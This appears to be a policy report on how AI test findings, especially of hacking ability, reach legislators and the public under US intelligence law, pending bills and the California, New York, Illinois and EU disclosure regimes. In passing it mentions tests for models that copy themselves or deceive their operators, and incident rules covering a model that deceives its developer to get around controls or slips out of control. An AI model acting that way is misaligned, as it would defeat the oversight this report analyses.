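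Some instructions to the agencies are secret. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) refers to a classified schedule of spending that the president may not publish, with a few exceptions. Committees also commonly attach a classified annex to their report on such a bill and use it to request specific information from agencies. An annex could already require the NSA to report its AI test results without outsiders knowing. The intelligence committees may therefore receive more than the public text of the law requires.

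### Briefing only the leaders

A separate section, 3093, covers covert action, which roughly means efforts to influence events abroad without revealing that the United States is behind them. The president must approve each operation in writing and normally report it to both intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, he can instead tell only eight members of Congress: the Speaker and the minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each committee. He must give them his reasons in writing and reconsider the restriction within 180 days.

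Testing an American company's model inside the United States isn't covert action, so this procedure doesn't cover it. It might cover later use of the model. If the president approved using the model in a secret attack on a foreign power grid, the eight leaders would hear about the operation and probably learn something about what the model can do. Agencies have also sometimes briefed only the heads of the intelligence committees on sensitive programs that weren't covert action, relying on custom and the "due regard" clause.

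Such small briefings are a poor way to explain technical subjects. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney about a secret surveillance program he had just learned of. "I am neither a technician nor an attorney," he wrote, and he said he couldn't evaluate the program without consulting staff or counsel. A senator told that a model completed six of ten attacks would have the same trouble. She would need someone to point out that ten attacks is a small sample and to ask how many tokens the testers allowed.

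### Whether testing a model counts as intelligence

The National Security Act doesn't fully define "intelligence activities", stating only that the term includes covert action and financial intelligence. Two other definitions differ on whether AI tests count as intelligence activities.

Executive Order 12333, the standing order on US intelligence, defines "intelligence activities" as everything it authorizes the intelligence agencies to do. For the NSA, that includes protecting the government's most sensitive networks, so a test of a model's hacking ability would probably qualify. The 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee focuses on information about foreign countries, counterintelligence and clandestine operations. A test of an American product on an American computer doesn't obviously fit any of those categories.

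Important NSA findings probably reach the intelligence committees. The stronger legal argument is that the NSA's model testing is intelligence work, because an intelligence agency runs the tests with intelligence money and learns which models could help it break into foreign networks. The agency also depends on the committees for its budget, so it would be unwise to argue otherwise. But an official who would prefer not to report a finding could make a respectable legal argument that the NSA tests models as a kind of product safety work, under Executive Order 14409 and not under its intelligence authorities.

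The duty almost certainly doesn't cover most work by the Commerce Department's testing center, which isn't part of an intelligence agency. If the center found that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, it would have to tell the committees only if it had run the test for an intelligence agency. A company's own tests are even less likely to be covered. The secret channel therefore works best for findings about hacking, the NSA's specialty, and leaves out many of the biological and chemical findings that legislators might consider just as urgent.

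### Committees with authority over AI

Most of the legislators who would write a law on AI testing don't sit on the intelligence committees. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee oversee NIST, and House Energy and Commerce has authority over much of the technology industry. The National Security Act doesn't entitle any of these three committees to a notice. The armed services committees may hear more, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

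Senate rules reserve seats on the Intelligence Committee for members of the Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees, and House rules for its intelligence committee are similar. Neither chamber reserves a seat for a member of a committee that handles technology. The Senate Intelligence Committee can share secrets with another committee or senator under its own rules, so it could brief the Commerce Committee, but nothing requires it to.

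The phrase "fully and currently informed" comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which required that a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy be kept so informed. The committee's members knew the nuclear secrets and also wrote the laws governing them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, by which time critics thought it had grown too close to the program it oversaw. A joint committee on AI could also bring secret knowledge and lawmaking together, but in time it might grow too close to what it oversees.

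Informing more committees increases the risk of a leak. In the earlier invented example, briefing eight legislators raised the chance of a leak from 25.9 to 26.5 percent. Adding the chair and senior minority member of four more committees would raise it to 27.1 percent, and giving each of those eight a cleared technical adviser would raise it to 27.7. Briefing 400 more members and staff would raise it to about 51 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that officials could brief a few people from each committee responsible for AI at little extra risk.

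### What a briefed senator can tell the public

In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly discussed what the NSA had told him about Anthropic's Mythos. Voters seldom learn more than this about a secret evaluation, but they had only his account of what the agency had said and no published test to compare it with.

Even an accurate statement of this kind is hard to interpret. Suppose a senator reports that a model "got into" eight of ten government systems. The testers may have given the model the systems' source code and asked it to look for flaws, or they may have given it only an internet address. The second result would be far more alarming. If an official then replies that the senator misunderstood, the public, which knows less than either of them, can't tell who is right. The news that Mythos's testers had found flaws in secret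 government systems also left it unclear what access the model had. A short unclassified summary could state what access the model had, how much help people gave it and whether anyone had fixed the flaws, without showing an attacker where the flaws were.

Members who keep strictly to the secrecy rules can only hint at what they know. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, but he wasn't free to explain. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

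The Senate does have a procedure for releasing secrets without the president's consent, in section 8 of the 1976 resolution:

1. The Intelligence Committee votes to disclose the information because it believes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. If the executive branch wants the information to stay classified, the committee notifies the president and the Senate's leaders.
3. The president has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
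4. If he objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session. The Senate can approve the release, refuse it or leave the decision to the committee.

Step 1 requires a majority on a committee that the president's party may control, as it did in 2026. The House has a similar procedure, and its Intelligence Committee used it in January 2018 to release a Republican memo about FBI surveillance. President Trump approved the release within days. The Senate appears never to have voted to publish a secret over a president's objection.

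A senator acting alone can rely on the Constitution, which protects members from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But the Senate can punish a member who reveals secrets, for example by removing him from the committee, and agencies may tell his colleagues less afterward.

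Committees have usually preferred to negotiate, which takes time. The Senate Intelligence Committee voted in April 2014 to seek the release of its findings on CIA interrogation, and the two sides argued over redactions until December. Eight months may be tolerable for a historical inquiry, but it would be too long for most findings about a model's hacking ability, because rival models can catch up sooner.

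### Lawmakers and the unpublished framework

In the summer of 2026 lawmakers also struggled to see the government's testing rules, which should have been easier to share than the results. On August 3 an official said the White House had finished its voluntary framework. Two days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". That month senators wrote to ask the administration for its policy on limiting access to models, and offered to take any secret details in a classified annex. The administration may have briefed some legislators privately, but the ones who complained evidently did not feel informed.

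A letter from a senator doesn't oblige anyone to answer. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't help much more. Its exemptions don't authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, but the executive branch applies that rule only to requests from a chamber or a committee, and treats requests from individual members like those from ordinary citizens. A committee could subpoena the framework, though in 2026 Republicans chaired every committee and would have had to confront a president of their own party.

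A 1928 law gives members of the minority an unusual power to request information from executive agencies. Any seven members of the main House oversight committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, can make a request on subjects their committee handles. Agencies have resisted such requests, and the courts have not settled whether the members can enforce them. Members might be able to use the law to get records from the Treasury or the Commerce Department, but the White House could argue that it doesn't apply to the president's own staff.

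A legislator who had read the framework could judge whether the process needed supporting legislation, without knowing any model's test results.

### What the 2027 intelligence bill would add

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its 2027 authorization bill, S. 4615, on or before May 20, 2026, about two weeks before Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Most of the bill's title on AI concerns how intelligence agencies use AI and how to protect AI companies from foreign spies, but several sections would give Congress more information about what models can do.

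Section 705 would require the director of national intelligence to report on new uses of AI that the agencies were considering for the coming year. The first report would be due 90 days after the bill became law, with another every 180 days until October 2032. Each would be classified and would describe the tests the agencies had run, the tests they still needed and whether they could pay for them. If the NSA planned to use Mythos to look for flaws in foreign networks, the committees would see what its tests had shown. But section 705 wouldn't cover a model that the agency had tested, found dangerous and had no plan to use.

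Section 708 comes closer to a duty to report dangerous abilities. It would require the intelligence agencies' research arm to test frontier models in isolated environments to see how an enemy's AI might attack the agencies' own systems. The research arm would brief the intelligence committees 30 days after finishing or 180 days after the bill became law, whichever came first. But the briefing would cover only weaknesses in intelligence systems and would not have to be in writing.

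Section 710 would give the NSA's director 90 days to brief the committees on how many software flaws AI systems were finding, and on whether the case for disclosing flaws changes as attackers find them faster. The director would also have to report on whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which agencies decide whether to reveal a flaw, could handle weaknesses in AI systems. This would give Congress a chance to reconsider rules based on the assumption that a flaw can stay secret for years.

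Section 704 would also affect what the public learns, by letting outside researchers use an NSA facility to test unreleased models if the developers agreed. The NSA could restrict what the researchers published "only to the extent necessary" to protect classified or proprietary information. They could otherwise publish freely, which reverses the usual position in NSA testing. A developer could still claim that an embarrassing result was proprietary. The section would also direct the NSA to use computing resources provided under Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had already rescinded.

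Section 701 would create a three-year program for the NSA to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that work for the military or the spy agencies. The intelligence would cover foreign attempts to steal or copy models and to use them in designing weapons. Anything a company told the government under the program would be exempt from federal and state public-records laws, and officials would have no discretion to release it. A company would need permission to share what the NSA told it with anyone outside the program or the intelligence agencies. These terms are understandable for intelligence about spies, but a company might also use the program to pass on facts about its model's abilities, and the public could not then obtain the government's copy.

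The bill would also require intelligence officials to notify the committees immediately when they declassify certain information, although that material would soon become public anyway. It would not require notice when an official classifies an evaluation or decides not to publish one.

None of these sections would require the NSA to tell Congress when a model reached the threshold under Executive Order 14409. A short amendment could add that requirement. Another law already requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, so Congress has accepted tight deadlines for comparably secret information. The best argument against this requirement is that Congress already receives more reports than its members can read, and S. 4615 itself would repeal some existing ones. If officials sent a notice only when a model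 crossed a severe threshold, it should add little reading.

### Secret testing to inform Congress

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require the Energy Department to test advanced models in a classified program. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

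Hawley introduced the bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test data on which to base regulation. The Energy Department would have 90 days after the bill became law to start the program and 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for regulating AI. The plan would have to summarize the test results, including any sign that models could copy themselves, deceive their operators or help make weapons. The department would update the plan at least once a year.

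This would give Congress a better overview than it has now, and the bill addresses the plan to Congress as a whole, not just to the intelligence committees. But it would work badly as a warning, because testers who found a dangerous ability 100 days after the bill became law could wait another 260 days before telling any legislator, and a finding made just after an annual update could wait almost a year. The developer would get a formal report on its own model, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish the results or the plan. The bill calls for independent assessors to work inside the classified program, so someone other than the department could catch mistakes.

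### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. He had five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies much more on publication by companies than on secret government testing.

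The bill would apply to companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with higher revenue and AI spending. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the tiers are based on a 36-month lookback and include a company's affiliates. A "large" developer has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over that period. A "very large" developer has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

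A developer would have to publish a report by the time it deployed a new model, describing each assessment of catastrophic risk under its safety framework and giving the results. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon. Large developers would also have to publish their frameworks, including how they set their thresholds, so readers could compare a company's results with its thresholds, which they can't do with the NSA's results. But the text doesn't specify a level of detail, so a company might try to comply with a single sentence saying that its model stayed below the threshold.

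To address the security objection, the bill would let a developer redact its report to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity, its risk-prevention methods or its trade secrets. The developer would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the full version to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It could also postpone publishing the report if, for security reasons, it released the model only to customers bound by confidentiality, though Commerce would still get the report at once. The delay would suit a model that a company first shares with a few network operators so that they can prepare. But the bill sets no limit on the delay, so a company that never released the model more widely would never have to publish the report.

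Officials would hear about other problems faster than the public. Developers would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model. A high score on a hacking test wouldn't count as an incident. Normally every three months, large developers would also send Commerce a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from models they used internally. From 2028 the under secretary would give Congress a yearly report on safety incidents, with the companies' names removed and the figures combined. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the original incident reports and quarterly summaries, but the bill doesn't promise these to any committee of Congress.

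### Following one finding through the FRONTIER Act

The bill's strongest provision on new findings applies only to very large developers, which would have to hire a licensed outside assessor. Suppose an assessor decides on March 1 that its last favorable report on a company is no longer valid because the company's model has a new skill at attacking water plants. The assessor would have until March 8 to send a supplemental report to Commerce and the company. If it thought the danger was imminent, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce by March 4.

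The secretary could then order the company to suspend or restrict the model. If he issued the order on March 6, four committees would have to receive a copy by March 9, with the reasons and any technical assessment: Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the two Judiciary committees. The intelligence and House Science committees aren't on the list. The documents would be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary.

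If the secretary decided not to act, he would not have to tell any committee. Committees would get a report every six months on his emergency powers, but it would cover the orders he issued, not the warnings he declined to act on. The company would have to publish the assessor's regular reports, which come at least twice a year, but not the supplemental one. A state attorney general who had signed up would receive the supplemental report, but the committees that oversee the secretary might know nothing about it. This is the bill's most serious gap, because legislators have most reason to ask questions when an official has seen a warning and done nothing. A simple fix would be to send the committees a copy of every imminent-danger alert when the secretary receives it.

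The rules on publishing orders have a smaller gap. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, which can last up to 45 days. The Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models, for example, lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, if officials had imposed them because they feared an imminent catastrophe, they would have had to use the bill's procedure and give the four committees their reasons within three days, but they could have lifted the restrictions without publishing those reasons.

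The bill has stronger safeguards against excessive redaction in outside assessors' reports than in companies' own test reports. Companies could redact an outside assessor's report only as far as "reasonably necessary", and the attorney general or a participating state attorney general could ask the under secretary to review a redaction that looked too broad. The section on companies' own test reports has neither safeguard. Commerce would hold the full text of both kinds of report, so officials could spot excessive redactions, but an outsider who suspected them in a company's own report would have no procedure for challenging them.

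This table compares the main reporting duties in the three bills. "Commerce" means the new under secretary.

| Bill and duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Secrecy | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938: plan based on tests | The testing program | Congress | 360 days after enactment, then yearly | Tests classified; no rule for the plan | Not required |
| S. 4615: new uses of AI | An agency considers a new use | Intelligence committees | 90 days after enactment, then every 180 days | Classified | None |
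| FRONTIER: model report | Deployment of a new or substantially changed model | The public, with an unredacted copy to Commerce | By deployment | Redactions; delay for confidential releases | Yes |
| FRONTIER: internal-use summary | Regular schedule | Commerce and participating state attorneys general | Usually every 3 months | Confidential | None |
| FRONTIER: supplemental report | An assessor's earlier finding no longer holds | Commerce, the developer and participating state attorneys general | 7 days | Exempt from public-records requests | Not required |
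| FRONTIER: emergency order | The secretary restricts a model | Four committees | 3 days | Unclassified where practicable, with a possible secret annex | Final orders only |

### The proposals of late 2026

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own disclosure rules for catastrophic AI risks, including rules on test results. Transformer, an AI news outlet, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. The revision would not set binding federal safety standards. According to Transformer, the revision, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

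Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from developers, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text. Their announcement doesn't mention a duty to notify Congress.

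Transformer reported that the discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would probably find more than outsiders do, but disclosure could become harder because an official might be able to classify their results. A rule preserving developers' right to publish their own tests would reduce this risk.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reported that it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under such a system, a model's release would show that the regulator had approved it. But unless the law required the regulator to publish its decisions, the public might not learn why it approved a model or whether it had rejected others.

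A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Commerce Department's testing center to track how well AI systems can research and build their successors. This ability falls outside the NSA's process under Executive Order 14409, which covers only hacking. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

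None of the three proposals that Transformer compared had become law by December 4, 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump the same month. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

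## Laws that require developers to disclose their findings

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws on disclosing AI test results, but Congress had not. These laws mainly cover what a company learns from its own tests, and federal officials usually can't classify that information. Each law requires developers to publish some findings and file others confidentially with an agency. None entitles a legislature to be told about a critical finding.

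### California's published half

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds and tests models against them, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased model weights. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company's threshold for severe hacking ability is five completed attacks out of ten, and its new model completes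 six. The company could raise the threshold to seven, but it would have to publish the change and explain why.

The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how involved outside evaluators were. A company can put this information in its system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model. The law doesn't define "summary", so either a table of scores or a sentence saying that the model crossed the threshold might qualify.

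Under SB 53, giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can let the NSA test an unreleased model without publishing anything. Letting a dozen banks use the model does count, even if nobody else has access. A company that wants to give trusted partners early access must therefore publish when that access begins, and can protect the details only by summarizing or redacting them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is less strict and would let a company postpone its report during a confidential release.

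The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out many cyberattacks. The threshold for harm is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help from a model is enough for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A study showing that amateurs could make a nerve agent with a model's help would clearly be about catastrophic risk, but a study showing that they could use it to shut down hospitals might not be. Many companies test for both, and the law doesn't stop them from publishing the results of either.

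### California's confidential half

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

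Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents: harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The definition does not cover a high score on a hacking test.

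The office's copies of both kinds of filing are exempt from the state's public-records law. The Legislature explained that the documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This reasoning resembles the roadmap objection, but the exemption covers whole documents, including parts that would not help an attacker.

A developer can redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require the developer to send that version to anyone, and no official reviews the redactions before publication.

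These rules also don't apply to what a company leaves out. If its full test report describes 30 worrying transcripts and its summary mentions two, the company has summarized the report without redacting it, so it doesn't have to mark or justify the omission of the other 28. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives some protection, but it doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

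The Legislature will receive three yearly reports, the first due by January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will provide anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for reports from employees. The Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions. None of these reports is designed to include test results. The office and the attorney general may also send the Legislature individual incident reports after strongly considering the security risks, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries of risk from internal use.

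A finding could still reach legislators through a whistleblower. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public. The attorney general may then send the employee's report to the Legislature. If a company found that a model it used only internally could attack water plants, such a report would be the clearest legal way for a state senator to find out.

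### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment brought the law closer to California's. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats many of SB 53's definitions and duties word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, does the same. In both New York and Illinois, large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports, which they may redact on the same grounds as in California. They must also send the state confidential summaries of risk from internal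 use.

The main differences are in timing and checking.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Confidential filings go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
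| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly |
| First incident report to the legislature | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's annual report goes to eight legislators: the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's technology committee. Federal covert-action briefings also go to eight people, but half of New York's eight sit on the committees that would write a law on AI. The report may also include anything the state office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and the Illinois report has a similar clause. Officials in both states could therefore tell legislators that, for example, three companies had found that their models could attack industrial equipment. They wouldn't have to, and they must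 leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

New York officials may share the summaries of risk from internal use with other government bodies, which California's law doesn't expressly allow. They can also write rules requiring more reporting or publication, so the state could later define how detailed a summary must be without passing another law.

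New York's text seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports filed under section 1421 from the records law, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. Someone requesting the reports might argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. The state would probably reply that the intention is obvious, and it could also rely on other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

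Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents at the developer's premises without taking notes.

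The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but the company may still redact it on the usual grounds.

The text requires an audit of the company's compliance, although Morrison Foerster describes it as an audit of the models' safety. An auditor doesn't have to rerun the hacking tests or judge whether ten simulated attacks were enough. But compliance includes following the framework and not misleading the public, so a good auditor could compare the published summary with the full results. This would be the first legally required check on what a summary leaves out.

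The transparency-report duty starts in January 2027, but the framework that the required test summaries depend on isn't mandatory in Illinois until 2028. This gap probably won't matter much, because a company large enough to be covered will already have a framework under California's law.

A future federal standard could replace some of this reporting. All three states let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that the state has accepted as at least as strict. New York still requires the developer to send the state a copy of anything it files with the federal government. In Illinois, following an approved federal standard would satisfy the whole law, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

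### The EU's AI Act

European rules require developers to give the regulator more detail than the American state laws do, but it is less clear what the public will see. The AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" additional duties to test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. Systemic risk includes risks to public health, safety and security that could spread widely. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

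activeMind.legal's *Article 55* notes that officials must keep confidential the information developers give them, under Article 78 of the AI Act. Article 78 protects national security interests and classified information, among other things. It also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to keep it secure.

Article 78 adds that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement. A critique on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that the two aims don't balance in practice, and proposes that regulators get access on confidential but enforceable terms. A regulator can see a secret without making it public, so a company's worry about publication is a poor reason to refuse the AI Office.

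The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A hacking system that a company built only for a national spy agency would be exempt. But if the company also sold the underlying model to the public, the agency's contract wouldn't exempt the public version. *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, although EU law treats the two differently, and that the exception departs from earlier EU case law.

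There is another exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market, though it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives the details for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Meta declined to sign when the Code opened for signature in 2025.

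A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report may be up to 15 business days late if the signatory sends an interim report and the office thinks it is acting in good faith. The only redactions allowed are those "required by national security laws" that bind the signatory, so it cannot redact this copy to protect trade secrets. The signatory also keeps a detailed description of its evaluations, including the results and strategies, which the office can request.

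Under the Code, a company has to update its report if a larger computing budget, a new tool or a better test undermines its case that its model is safe enough. It should finish the update within a reasonable time, then give it to the office within five business days. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. A California developer that discovers a new ability in an unchanged model after release has no equivalent duty to publish a new report.

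The Code requires less disclosure to the public than to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary describes the test results and safeguards at a high level, and leaves out whatever would undermine those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If a model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, the company doesn't have to publish a summary. A company could also argue that nobody outside the AI Office needs its summary to reduce a risk. The people who secure private networks would disagree, but the Code gives them no procedure for objecting.

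The full reports may be worth stealing. Under the Code, companies tell the AI Office about developments that change the overall risk, such as new scaling laws, more efficient designs and cheaper training techniques. These are the algorithmic insights a rival would most want. The roadmap objection therefore applies more strongly to the confidential reports than to the public summaries. Since the reports are already secret, the remedy is better security at the AI Office.

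A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The incident reports go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires anyone to send these or the Model Reports to the European Parliament.

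### EU powers in December 2026

Companies had to follow the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2, 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), officials can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines. A later amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some of them until 2028, but didn't delay these powers.

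*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, 3 percent is €300 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, less than an hour of that company's turnover.

### The network-attack finding under each law

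Suppose the company from the earlier example releases its model worldwide in March 2028, when all four laws should be fully in force. The model completed six of ten simulated network attacks without human help, above the company's threshold of five, and found two unpatched flaws in common software. The company has signed the European Code and treats crossing its threshold as a sign of catastrophic risk.

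| Law | Published | Filed or shown in confidence | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The threshold, and a summary saying that the model crossed it | A summary of the risk from the company's own use of the model | The ten networks, the prompts and tools, and the two flaws; perhaps the exact score |
| New York | The same | The same | The same |
| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same, plus whatever the auditor needs to see | The same, except what the auditor sees |
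| EU | Perhaps a high-level description of the results | The results, with detailed test methods on request | The two flaws, unless they appear in something the AI Office requests |

The roadmap objection is strongest for the flaws and the attack code, and none of the four laws would make the company publish them. The public would learn the threshold result and possibly the score.

If the company kept the model for its own staff, it wouldn't have to publish anything about the finding. The three states would get a confidential summary, perhaps three months later, and only if the company had assessed the risk from internal use. The AI Office wouldn't get a Model Report, because the model wouldn't be on the market. So the states' laws give officials more information about an unreleased model than the Code does.

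The result reverses if the company releases the model with a score of two and finds six months later that a larger token budget raises the score to six. The company would have to update its Model Report for the AI Office. In the three states, the finding might appear in the next confidential summary, but the public report could still describe a model that completed two attacks. The ban on misleading statements may require a correction if the company keeps repeating the old result. It is less clear whether the company must correct a report that was accurate when published.

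The states' laws would usually not cover the result if the NSA had run the test. A transparency report has to summarize only the assessments a company carries out under its own framework. The company must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved, which might reveal that the government had tested the model, but not what the government found.

### Practice in California

Some developers published more than SB 53 requires, though it is hard to know how much of this was due to the law. The Legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic released a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and the announcement included the kind of result that a transparency report must summarize.

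In an early dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The group argued that because OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, the framework called for safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and said the wording had been ambiguous.

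Outsiders could have this argument only because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's rating. But an ambiguous framework makes it easier for a company to defend whatever it did. Only the attorney general can take such a claim to court, and a judge would have to decide what the company had promised. Clearer thresholds would help the public, but they would also make the company that writes them easier to sue.

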